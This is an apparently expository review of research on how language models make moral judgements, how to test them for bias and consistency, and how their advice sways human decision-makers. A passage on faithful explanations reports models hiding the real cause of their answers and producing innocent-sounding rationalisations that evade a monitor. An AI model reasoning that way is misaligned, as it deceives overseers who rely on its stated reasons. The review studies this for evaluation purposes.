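| State a moral principle, then apply it | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
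| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Thinking step by step cut omission bias by more than half, but about half of that gain reappeared as action bias. The last two instructions are roughly what one would tell a colleague to do, but they made matters worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which has to answer first tends to choose inaction and then uses the remaining steps to justify it. These results are averages, and the models differed widely. Stating a principle first helped most of them, but it raised the smaller Llama model's omission bias rate from 0.491 to 0.896. An office that uses an instruction from a published study therefore has to test it on its own model.

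### Labels, wording and the date

People might care about a reversed default, but models' verdicts also change in response to differences that nobody could care about. In the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, members of the public chose which group a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto gave similar choices to four language models in 2024 and reported that most of them shared the human preferences for saving people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

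That result is now mainly of historical interest. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment and found that the program that generated the cases had put the larger group under "Case 1" about three times as often as under "Case 2". A model that always picked "Case 1", whatever its content, would therefore have appeared to base its choices on group size. When Oh and Demberg replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", the small Llama 2 model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed.

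Oh and Demberg then balanced the cases and presented each one in 16 forms. They changed the labels, swapped the order, altered the punctuation between sections, or turned the final instruction into a question. Llama 3.1 70B, the steadiest of the four models in this part of the study, gave the same answer to all 16 forms in only 12.61 per cent of cases. The model could do the task, because when one option killed nobody, it chose that option 99 per cent of the time with the "Case" labels and 94 per cent of the time with the letter labels.

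Oh and Demberg conclude that such models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas, but some of the instability they found may be indifference that the format doesn't let the model express. When two groups differed only in species, rewording changed the larger Llama model's answer 16 per cent of the time on average, compared with 22 per cent when they differed only in number and 70 per cent when they differed only in sex. A decent person has no preference between running over a man and running over a woman, and if forced to name one might well name whichever came first. The instability is still bad for the user, who receives an arbitrary pick that looks like a verdict. Oh and Demberg think that in such cases a model should decline to choose and warn the user, and a test should at least allow that answer.

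Refusals caused a different confusion in a 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, which reported that an OpenAI model built to reason before answering was more willing than the ordinary model GPT-4o to divert the trolley, killing one to save five. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the question and varied the wording. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said "yes" 14 per cent of the time. It said "yes" every time when Himmelreich described the scenario in full, and 99 per cent of the time when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. GPT-4o seldom said "no" to the original prompt. In 69 per cent of its replies it refused or gave no clear answer, probably because a request for personal advice about killing someone set off its safety training.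 Counting those replies as moral objections would misread the model.

These wordings are not quite equivalent, though Himmelreich treats them as if they were. An act can be permissible without being what you ought to do, so a model could coherently call it permissible and still advise against it. The full description makes a fairer comparison because it keeps the request for advice and only spells out what "trolley problem" refers to.

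GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. On 5 March 2026, 30 per cent of its replies to the original prompt were "yes". Nine days later the figure was 14 per cent, although the wording and the model version were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had altered a safety filter outside the model, but he can't rule out other causes, partly because he didn't record the code that OpenAI sends with each reply to identify the system behind it. A hospital or housing office that tests a model and uses it months later may therefore be using a different system under the same name.

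In the paired test by Lee and colleagues, this same GPT-4o had the lowest omission bias of the 13 models and was the most consistent, so a good result on one kind of variation evidently doesn't carry over to another.

### Newer models

The most encouraging results come from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), which compares five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model judged 100 scenarios in two modes, one with little or no preliminary reasoning and one with light reasoning. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings with the same meaning. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of those ten scenarios.

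That is much steadier than anything Oh and Demberg saw, and newer models probably are steadier. But ten pairs are too few to show much. By the Wilson formula, a score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72 per cent, and nine out of ten with a rate as low as 60 per cent. Madur, an independent researcher and the sole author, also wrote all the scenarios, and no panel of ethicists checked them. Paraphrasing also doesn't change which answer is the default, so a model that answered "no" to everything would score ten out of ten.

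Madur also varied details such as nationality, race or age in ten further scenarios. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict when these details changed in three of the ten scenarios, and GPT-5.5 did so in two. With reasoning on, each model did so in one. These numbers are again small, but this kind of variation may matter most for a public office.

All five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, agreement was near chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.08 without reasoning. Much of this low agreement follows from how Madur chose the 21, which are all the cases where at least one model dissented. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed on these cases. A four-to-one split gives six agreeing pairs and a three-to-two split gives four, so a single model must have disagreed with the other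 four in roughly 15 of the 21 cases.

With reasoning switched on, agreement on these cases rose to 6.7 pairs out of ten. Madur is cautious about this result, which is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Also, because these cases were chosen for disagreement, some of it would disappear by chance if the models were simply asked again. Alpha for all 100 scenarios rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, which suggests that any agreement the models gained on the disputed cases was mostly lost on others. The average amount of reasoning per answer ranged from 33 tokens (fragments of words) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

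The disagreement still matters to a buyer. If two steady models give opposite verdicts on a disputed case, whoever chose between them has in effect decided such cases in advance, probably based on price. Testing each model separately would never reveal the disagreement. An organisation choosing between models should give them the same hard cases and have someone with moral authority over the decisions read the cases where the models differ.

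### Choosing the cases and reading the results

A deployer's best source of test cases is its own old files, with names and other identifying details changed. Famous dilemmas are a poor substitute because they appear in the models' training data. In research that Professor Geva's team presented at the University of Warwick, models that recognised a test for a cognitive bias were less likely to give the typical human answer. That research wasn't specifically about moral cases, but it is a good reason to write new ones.

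The housing office needs two sets of files. A random sample of a few hundred shows how often the verdict changes in ordinary work. A second set, of cases on which experienced officials disagreed, is better for finding faults, because the bias was strongest where the five roles in Lee and colleagues' study disagreed most. The office should keep the results from the two sets separate. For each file, it should reverse the default, reverse the meaning of "yes", swap the order of the options and change one detail that should not matter, such as the claimant's nationality. Within each set, every outcome should appear equally often under each label and in each position.

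The test has to use the system as the officials will use it, with the same instructions, settings and reasoning mode. If they will ask in free text, a test that forces a "yes" or "no" measures something else. The office should ask each question several times, because a model can give different answers to the same words. It should record the date, the version and any system code. It has to repeat the test after every update, and every month or so even if nobody has announced one.

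Refusals and evasions need their own column in the results, next to the three rates. There is no published figure for how much omission bias is acceptable. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that deciding which biases to remove is itself an ethical choice, since some of them serve people well. The office might reasonably want its advice to favour continuing a family's payments while it investigates. If so, it should write that down as a rule that officials and claimants can read. A model that merely favours the default would continue Mr Costa's payments under one computer system and stop them under the other.

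A high average can also hide failures in important cases. A model that is consistent in 95 per cent of files may be inconsistent in nearly all of those that involve shared custody. The office could then let it list the facts in such files without recommending anything. Alternatively, the office could run both descriptions every time and show the official a recommendation only when the two answers point to the same outcome, so that she would at least know which cases were entirely up to her.

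Managers who saw an omission bias rate of 0.30 and deployed the model without telling the officials can't later claim they didn't know about the bias, and they should answer for the results.

None of these checks would have caught the error in the intensive-care case. The model could have recommended Mr Brandt under every wording and every default, each time because of the same four-year-old note about a wheelchair.

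## Checking what a machine notices and whether its stated reasons are its real ones

To find a fault like the misread wheelchair note, a hospital has to check whether the model picks out the facts that matter in a file and whether the reasons in the model's paragraph affected its verdict.

### Right answers for the right reasons

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan in *Nature* for testing whether language models have moral competence or only moral performance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it.

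Competence matters even to a hospital that gets acceptable answers, because the hospital can't test every case in advance. A model that scores wheelchair users lower because frail patients often use wheelchairs will be right about many of them, but wrong about someone who needs one only because of a broken ankle. Joshua May, a philosopher and one of Haas's co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026) that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of a newspaper's ethics columnist, but that talk of "moral expertise" assumes a capacity nobody has tests for.

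Haas and colleagues describe several obstacles to such tests. One is the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training text. They recommend writing new questions to which the familiar answer is wrong. Another obstacle is that moral judgements depend on many details at once. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would therefore vary the morally relevant and irrelevant details of each question, as well as its wording and format.

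Putting a recent date on the wheelchair note in Mrs Adler's file should change the model's assessment of her strength, while changing the weekday of her admission should have no effect. Testing only the weekday isn't enough, because a model that ignored the whole file would pass.

Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can deal with moral disagreement between cultures, and they suggest that different cultures may need their own evaluations. May doubts that any current system is morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

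Until recently hardly anyone ran tests like these. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethics of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 asked for justifications, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. In nearly all the papers, the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one gave the model unfiltered information, which is mostly what a patient's file contains.

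### Tidy cases and untidy ones

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral skill into five parts, which they test separately:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case;
- weighing how important each one is;
- explaining why each one matters;
- combining these reasons into an overall judgement;
- recognising what further information would help.

In the hospital, the last of these would have meant asking whether Mrs Adler still used the wheelchair.

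The first experiment used 12 short cases from earlier publications. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 22 members of the public answered them. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five skills, and four of the six did better at identifying the relevant features.

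For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished cases, removed morally loaded words, and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 were significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing them. The other three models were about level with the public. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining why a feature mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion.

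The size of the reversal is easier to judge as a rate of wins. Kilov and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β and estimates the chance that assessors prefer system *i* to system *j* as

1 / (1 + e^−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*))

The researchers set the public's strength at zero. For identifying features, Claude's strength was 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, so assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 53 per cent of the time on the tidy cases and 41 per cent on the untidy ones. The drop is noticeable, but Claude was being compared with human answers that the researchers had picked for their quality.

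The cause of the drop is uncertain. The second set of cases was new as well as untidy, so they could not have been in the models' training data. The public's answers also came from a new group of people, and if that group wrote better answers, every model would look worse by comparison. The philosophers did not beat the public on any skill. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps assessors without that training don't recognise a better analysis.

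All six models were old by 2026, and much of the same team has since reported a more hopeful result with newer ones. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added noise: an emotional story before the case, irrelevant details inside it, or an unrelated chat history. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but when software compared the lists with and without noise, their meaning was similar enough to pass the threshold for stability.

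This is compatible with the earlier finding because the two studies made the task hard in different ways. In the earlier study, the researchers removed the words that signal a moral problem. In the newer one, the researchers chose cases rich in moral vocabulary and added noise that left that vocabulary in place. The newer models can evidently ignore a distraction when the moral words are still there. A patient's file seldom contains such words, and might instead have an entry like "wheelchair" with a date beside it.

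The measure could also miss an error like the hospital's. Such software rates a list that includes "uses a wheelchair" as close in meaning to one that includes "used a wheelchair for six weeks four years ago", though the difference may be why Mrs Adler did not get the bed.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, removed a different kind of cue. They kept each dilemma and the person's demographic group the same, and varied only whether the text named the group or left the model to infer it. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the group was not named. The rise persisted when the model had inferred the group correctly, so it was not just a failure to recognise the group. A model that had learned to be careful around certain words would be expected to behave this way. A benefits office that tested for discrimination by writing a claimant's ethnicity into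 the file would therefore underestimate it, since its real files are more likely to contain a surname and a postcode.

### Marking models against philosophers

Another way to test what a model notices is to compare its analysis with an expert's. For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 dilemmas with marking schemes written by professional philosophers. Each scheme has roughly 10 to 30 criteria, weighted by importance. The criteria cover the considerations an answer should mention, the clarity of its reasoning, and the harmful advice it should avoid. A language model reads another model's free-form answer and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent.

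Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that this comparison is unfair. The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis might contain, whereas the models had to write an answer, and a sensible answer leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task. On a sample of 100 cases, they measured how much of each philosopher's scheme appeared in the model's own scheme:

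| Model | Score for a free answer (%) | Share captured when writing a scheme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The top three rows are good evidence that the original scores understated these models' knowledge. Zhu and Lazar also point out that nobody had asked people to write free answers to the same cases, so a score of 60 per cent might be better or worse than a person's.

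The bottom two rows are a problem for the reply. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model with about 3 billion adjustable numbers, captured almost as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 8-billion version captured more. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge, and in a sense it is. But a test that hardly separates a tiny model from some of the strongest probably isn't measuring the ability that would make anyone want a strong model's advice. Most moral problems call for some of the same headings, such as the people affected, their wishes, the likely harms and any promises made, and a model can list these without identifying which of them decides the case. The free answers, where a model has to select and organise, did separate the large models from the small ones.

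In 100 cases, with 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 considerations that only the models had included and 2,542 that only the philosophers had, a ratio of 2.26 to one. The philosophers seemed to have most to add in these cases, so the ratio might be higher in others. But much of the models' surplus is advice about how to reason. The label "practical wisdom or framing", which covers advice such as presenting a dilemma evenly, accounts for 2,559 of the models' additions and 542 of the philosophers'. The two sides were nearly equal on consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles combined, with 1,448 additions from the models and 1,330 from the philosophers.

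Their last argument is that the philosophers' criteria were often too specific. GPT-5.4 flagged 44 per cent of them as breaking the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. It rewrote those criteria, a second model checked the changes, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. Some of the old criteria did combine several demands, and an answer could fail them over a detail of phrasing. But specific criteria also help an examiner catch specific mistakes. Suppose a criterion for the hospital case was "Notes that Mrs Adler's wheelchair use ended four years ago". A more general version might be "Considers the patient's mobility". The paragraph that recommended Mr Brandt made a false claim about Mrs Adler's mobility, but it would still have met the general version.

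Models did most of the judging throughout. Kilov, Lazar and their co-authors object to this practice in their July paper, comparing it to students marking each other's homework, since a judge must already have the moral sensitivity it is supposed to detect. Lazar is an author of both papers. The objection is weaker here than it sounds, because checking whether a text mentions a given point takes less moral insight than thinking of the point. It is much stronger when a model decides which of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. It also applies to the low scores in the original benchmark, which came from the same kind of judge.

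Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't show whether a model's judgements come from the right sort of reasons. A hospital choosing a model could reasonably conclude that any modern one will produce a sensible list of considerations, and use its testing time to check whether the model gets the decisive fact right in the hospital's own files.

### What is right and what people do

A model might correctly predict that something matters to people and still give it little weight in its verdict. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested this with cases in which a person witnesses a crime. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. Six models answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it?"

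The models answered that reporting was right in more than 90 per cent of cases on average, and that they would do it themselves about as often. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and far less often when the culprit was someone close. When the culprit was a best friend who had broken into a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right because of justice and the danger to others, but predicted that many people would keep quiet out of loyalty.

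The paper describes this as an inconsistency that could make a model's advice feel detached from how people live. But thinking that people often fail to do what they should isn't inconsistent, and an adviser who recommended whatever most people do would be of little use. The more serious worry is that loyalty may itself be a moral reason. Someone who hesitates to report her brother for shoving a man in a corridor isn't obviously being weak, and in many cultures people would think worse of her if she didn't hesitate. A model that treats her hesitation only as a fact about how people behave takes her loyalty into account, but not as a reason that could bear on what she should do.

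The study can't settle whether the models do this, because it used one type of dilemma and yes-or-no answers. The researchers had people judge a subset of the cases, but they didn't observe what witnesses do. The models' "decisions" are also only statements, made with no risk of losing a brother. A manager who uses a model as an adviser needs to choose the question carefully. Asking how staff will react to a decision and asking whether it is fair may produce opposite answers about the same facts, and the manager should not treat one as an answer to the other.

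### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

The tests so far measure only what a model can list or say, so they don't show whether its stated reasons are the ones its verdict depended on.

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to exam-style questions and examining cases where a model switched its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The rest of the time, the written reasoning reached the answer some other way. These weren't moral questions, but a moral question gives a model even more room to offer reasons other than its real ones, because there are usually respectable reasons on both sides.

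In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable option. They separated the reasoning each model produced before its verdict from the justification it gave afterwards, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the main type of argument in each text, such as an argument from consequences, an established rule or analogy. They excluded GPT-5.4 from this comparison because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning. For each of the other eight models, the main type of argument differed between the two texts on at least 20 per cent of the dilemmas. In the triage case, this would be like the model choosing Mr Brandt by comparing survival chances and then defending the choice with a rule about frailty.

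The researchers also had the models answer critical questions about both texts. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely the consequences are. The models defended their reasoning better than their justifications, which is unfortunate for a committee because it will often see only the justification.

A mismatch between the two texts suggests that the justification is false but doesn't prove it. One model did all the classifying and may sometimes have labelled two versions of the same argument differently. People, too, can decide for one reason and mention another that they sincerely accept. A perfect match wouldn't prove that the justification is faithful either, because the reasoning text may leave out what mattered, as it did in the Anthropic experiment.

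Reading the reasoning more carefully won't solve this. Henselmans and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues of models trained on narrow kinds of malicious behaviour. Some of the models' reasoning contained open plans to deceive, and some contained innocent-sounding rationalisations that a monitor would miss. For Claude and Gemini, Henselmans and colleagues could obtain only provider-generated summaries of the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues showed in 2026 that such summaries can misrepresent the original. A triage committee member may therefore be reading a justification of a verdict alongside a summary of reasoning that may not have produced that verdict.

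A hospital can learn more about why a model recommends a patient by changing the patients' files than by reading the model's explanation. If a stated reason mattered, removing the fact behind it should make a difference. Suppose the hospital runs the two patients' files through the model 50 times, and the model recommends Mr Brandt in 46 runs, usually mentioning the wheelchair. The hospital then deletes the wheelchair note and repeats the test, and the model still recommends him 44 times. When the hospital restores the note and swaps only the patients' ages, the count falls to 19. In this invented example, the recommendation depended hardly at all on the wheelchair and heavily on age, which the model's explanations never mentioned.

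If two facts are each enough to produce the verdict, removing either one alone will change nothing, and both will look irrelevant. The hospital should therefore also remove the suspected facts together. The test can only detect the influence of factors that someone thinks to check, so the hospital has to consider age as well as less obvious candidates, such as the order of the files or the length of each patient's notes.

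### People do it too

People also give reasons that may not be their real ones. The usual example of moral dumbfounding is Haidt's students, who kept calling an act wrong after giving up every reason for saying so. People can also defend a view they never held. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate moral statements on a paper questionnaire, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. When the researchers asked people to explain their ratings, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

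So a committee that reasoned without a machine might also give the family a partly invented account. The machine is easier to check in one respect, because a hospital can run the same file 50 times with one fact changed, which it can't do with three clinicians who remember the patient. But people can commit themselves to the reasons they give. If a doctor says she put Mr Brandt first because he stood to gain more from the bed, her colleagues can hold her to that reason next week, when she would rather refuse the patient who stands to gain more.

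### Borrowed reasons

The committee owes Mrs Adler's daughter the reasons for its decision. Suppose the members voted for Mr Brandt because the model had named him, and their letter repeats the model's stated reason, that her mother had little physical reserve. If the hospital's tests later show that the wheelchair note made no difference to the model's verdict, then nobody acted on the reason in the letter, because the members followed a verdict that depended on something else.

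There is some truth in the objection that this doesn't matter. A good reason supports a decision whoever thought of it, and judges and doctors often work out their best arguments after making up their minds. If Mr Brandt really did stand to gain more from the bed, the committee could defend the choice by saying so.

The trouble comes when the daughter writes back that the ankle healed four years ago. If the members voted as they did because they thought her mother was frail, they would have to admit that they might have voted differently, and the hospital would have learned what went wrong. If they only copied the reason, she has refuted something that didn't influence them. They can apologise, ask the model for a better paragraph and send her that, and she could keep refuting paragraphs indefinitely without affecting the decision.

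Copying is also hard for readers to detect, since the letter reads the same either way. A tired clinician who has read a persuasive paragraph and agreed with it may sincerely remember the argument as her own, much as people in the questionnaire study defended ratings they had never given.

A reviewer can still adopt a reason from a machine. She has to check it against the file, decide that it is strong enough to settle the case, and be ready to vote the other way if it turns out to be false. She can then give it to the daughter as her own reason, even if it played no part in the model's verdict.

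## How machine advice changes the person who decides, and whom others blame

In experiments, people often accept machine output without checking it, and machine advice changes their verdicts more than they realise. Working with a machine also changes how responsible they feel for the result and how much others blame them for it.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on machine output although other evidence shows it is wrong, and errors of omission, in which she overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. The triage committee made an error of commission when it accepted the claim about the wheelchair although the original note was one click away. If Mr Brandt's file had recorded that he never wanted to go on a ventilator, and the committee had not noticed that the model left this out of its paragraph, that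 would have been an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because there is no false statement to trace.

A machine's mistakes are more dangerous when it has been reliable in the past. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes 1996 research by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka in which experienced pilots followed automated guidance that contradicted their training if the automation had been reliable before. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and gave some of them recommendations from an AI that was either better or worse at the task. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent more time on the CVs and were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically. The difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters,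 so an organisation can't rely on seniority as a safeguard.

Machine advice can also improve overall accuracy while introducing a new kind of error. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains may hide rare but severe failures. Suppose doctors misjudge 30 files in 1,000 when working alone and 15 when working with a model. If ten of those 15 files contain old entries that a doctor working alone would have dated correctly, the model has halved the errors but harmed ten patients who would have been safe without it.

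The form of the help matters too. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers, or both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), which summarises this line of research, reports that people given direct answers relied more on the system over time. This reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. Staff lose the habit of checking during the weeks when the system is accurate, so a short pilot with few errors would measure the time saved but not the decline in their ability to notice mistakes.

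Spatola adds that scarce time, productivity targets and approval from superiors all encourage people to accept AI output routinely. Spatola also cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to scrutinise it. A committee with twenty minutes to review two thick files may well find it easier to accept an AI-written paragraph than to check it.

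People leave some machine errors uncorrected on purpose. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) report in *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, seminar slides on their experiments, that users took advantage of a bot's failures instead of correcting them. A manager whose bonus depends on rejecting insurance claims may notice that the software has rejected too many and leave the rejections in place.

### Advice on moral questions

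The experiment that started much of the recent work suggests that a machine's advice can sway people's moral judgments, as it can their judgments about CVs, even though they usually have moral views of their own. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, depending on the wording. The researchers then showed one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser, to people who had to judge a trolley case. In the footbridge case, the advice reversed the majority's verdict.

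The same team repeated the footbridge case with new participants, and removed the supporting argument from half of the answers. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, report these percentages of people who thought it right to push the stranger:

| Study and source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
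| 2023, ChatGPT | 63 | 25 |
| 2023, moral adviser | 72 | 17 |
| 2025, ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 |
| 2025, ChatGPT, without an argument | 77 | 23 |
| 2025, moral adviser, with an argument | 75 | 18 |
| 2025, moral adviser, without an argument | 78 | 19 |

Including an argument with the advice made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant, take any advice as an easy way out, and then find reasons for the verdict they have adopted. They didn't measure whether people felt relieved, so this is only one possible explanation. But if the arguments don't affect people's verdicts, a hospital would gain little by hiding the model's paragraph and showing the committee only the name it recommends.

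The table suggests that telling people the advice comes from an AI may weaken its effect slightly but leaves most of it in place, although both papers conclude that knowing the source hardly matters. In the 2023 study, the gap between the two kinds of advice was 38 percentage points when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT and 55 when it was attributed to the moral adviser, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap was also smaller for ChatGPT in the 2025 study, but that difference was not significant either.

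People also failed to notice the effect. Eighty per cent of participants in the 2023 study said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements they said they would have made differed according to the advice they had read. Sixty-seven per cent thought other participants would have made the same judgement without it, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the others. So a reviewer's sincere assurance that the machine didn't influence her is weak evidence.

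The size of the effect is less certain. Nobody in either experiment judged the case without advice, so the gaps compare people given opposite advice and don't measure how far either group moved. Of the 1,851 people recruited for the 2023 study, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who had ignored the advice may have been more likely to forget it and so be excluded. The cases were also imaginary, and participants had no file to check anything against.

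An independent follow-up, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), found a similar influence. In two studies with 1,925 people in total, ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's, though it had less effect on some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of making mistakes were more easily influenced, but this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. Telling staff to trust the machine less may therefore have little effect on the people most likely to follow its advice.

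### Whether the influence lasts

A hospital would worry more about a gradual change in its doctors' values than about advice that swayed a single case. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from fixed moral rules and one that argued as a utilitarian. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

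The researchers measured the two moral inclinations separately. In some of the dilemmas, harming someone would not bring about the best outcome, so both theories reject it. In the others, the harm would bring about the best outcome, and the theories conflict. Let *R*₁ be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects in the first group and *R*₂ the share in the second. The standard formulas are:

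utilitarian inclination *U* = *R*₁ − *R*₂

rule-based inclination *D* = *R*₂ / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects 90 per cent of the acts in the first group and 60 per cent in the second has *U* = 0.30 and *D* = 0.86. If a chatbot persuades her to reject only 40 per cent in the second group, *U* rises to 0.50 while *D* falls only to 0.80. The method thus attributes the change mainly to her caring more about outcomes rather than less about rules.

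Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe this as slight decay, but the first difference fell by about 40%. The participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers. In a second study, the chatbots also affected how people evaluated social and political policies, which partly addresses this concern.

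Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts that a participant had rated above five and for strictness about those rated below five. Among the 47 participants who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts first rated above five had fallen from 7.48 to 6.81. Among the 26 who had also rated acts below five, the average for those acts had risen from 3.19 to 4.67. Ratings did not change after neutral conversations about other acts.

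The study's design makes these seemingly alarming results hard to interpret. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate the same thing again. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations started near the middle, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this explanation out. They also write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, although the ratings right after the conversation and at the follow-up did not differ significantly. They infer that nobody noticed the persuasion because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but those ratings don't directly show whether participants noticed it.

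*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, found a weaker effect. Robot advisers swayed people as much as human advisers did, even after people had worked with them for some time, but people often returned to their first preference when they received different advice. The studies are compatible, because a single recommendation has much less influence than a long discussion with a chatbot that always argues for the same side. A triage committee that consults one model every week for a year is closer to the long discussion. The chatbots in both 2026 studies had instructions to persuade, so whether an ordinary model would shift the committee members' values depends on whether it consistently leans in one direction.

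### When people guess who wrote the answer

In a moral Turing test, people read moral judgements and guess whether a human or a machine wrote them. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios, including the footbridge case, from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. They then asked 230 other people to guess whether each answer came from a human or a machine, and to say whether they agreed with its verdict and reasoning. Participants identified the author correctly 64 per cent of the time with the older version and 71 per cent with the newer one, using clues such as typing errors, length and the word "I". Accuracy fell when the machine's answers were shortened and given spelling mistakes, and was below 60 per cent in the most emotional dilemmas.

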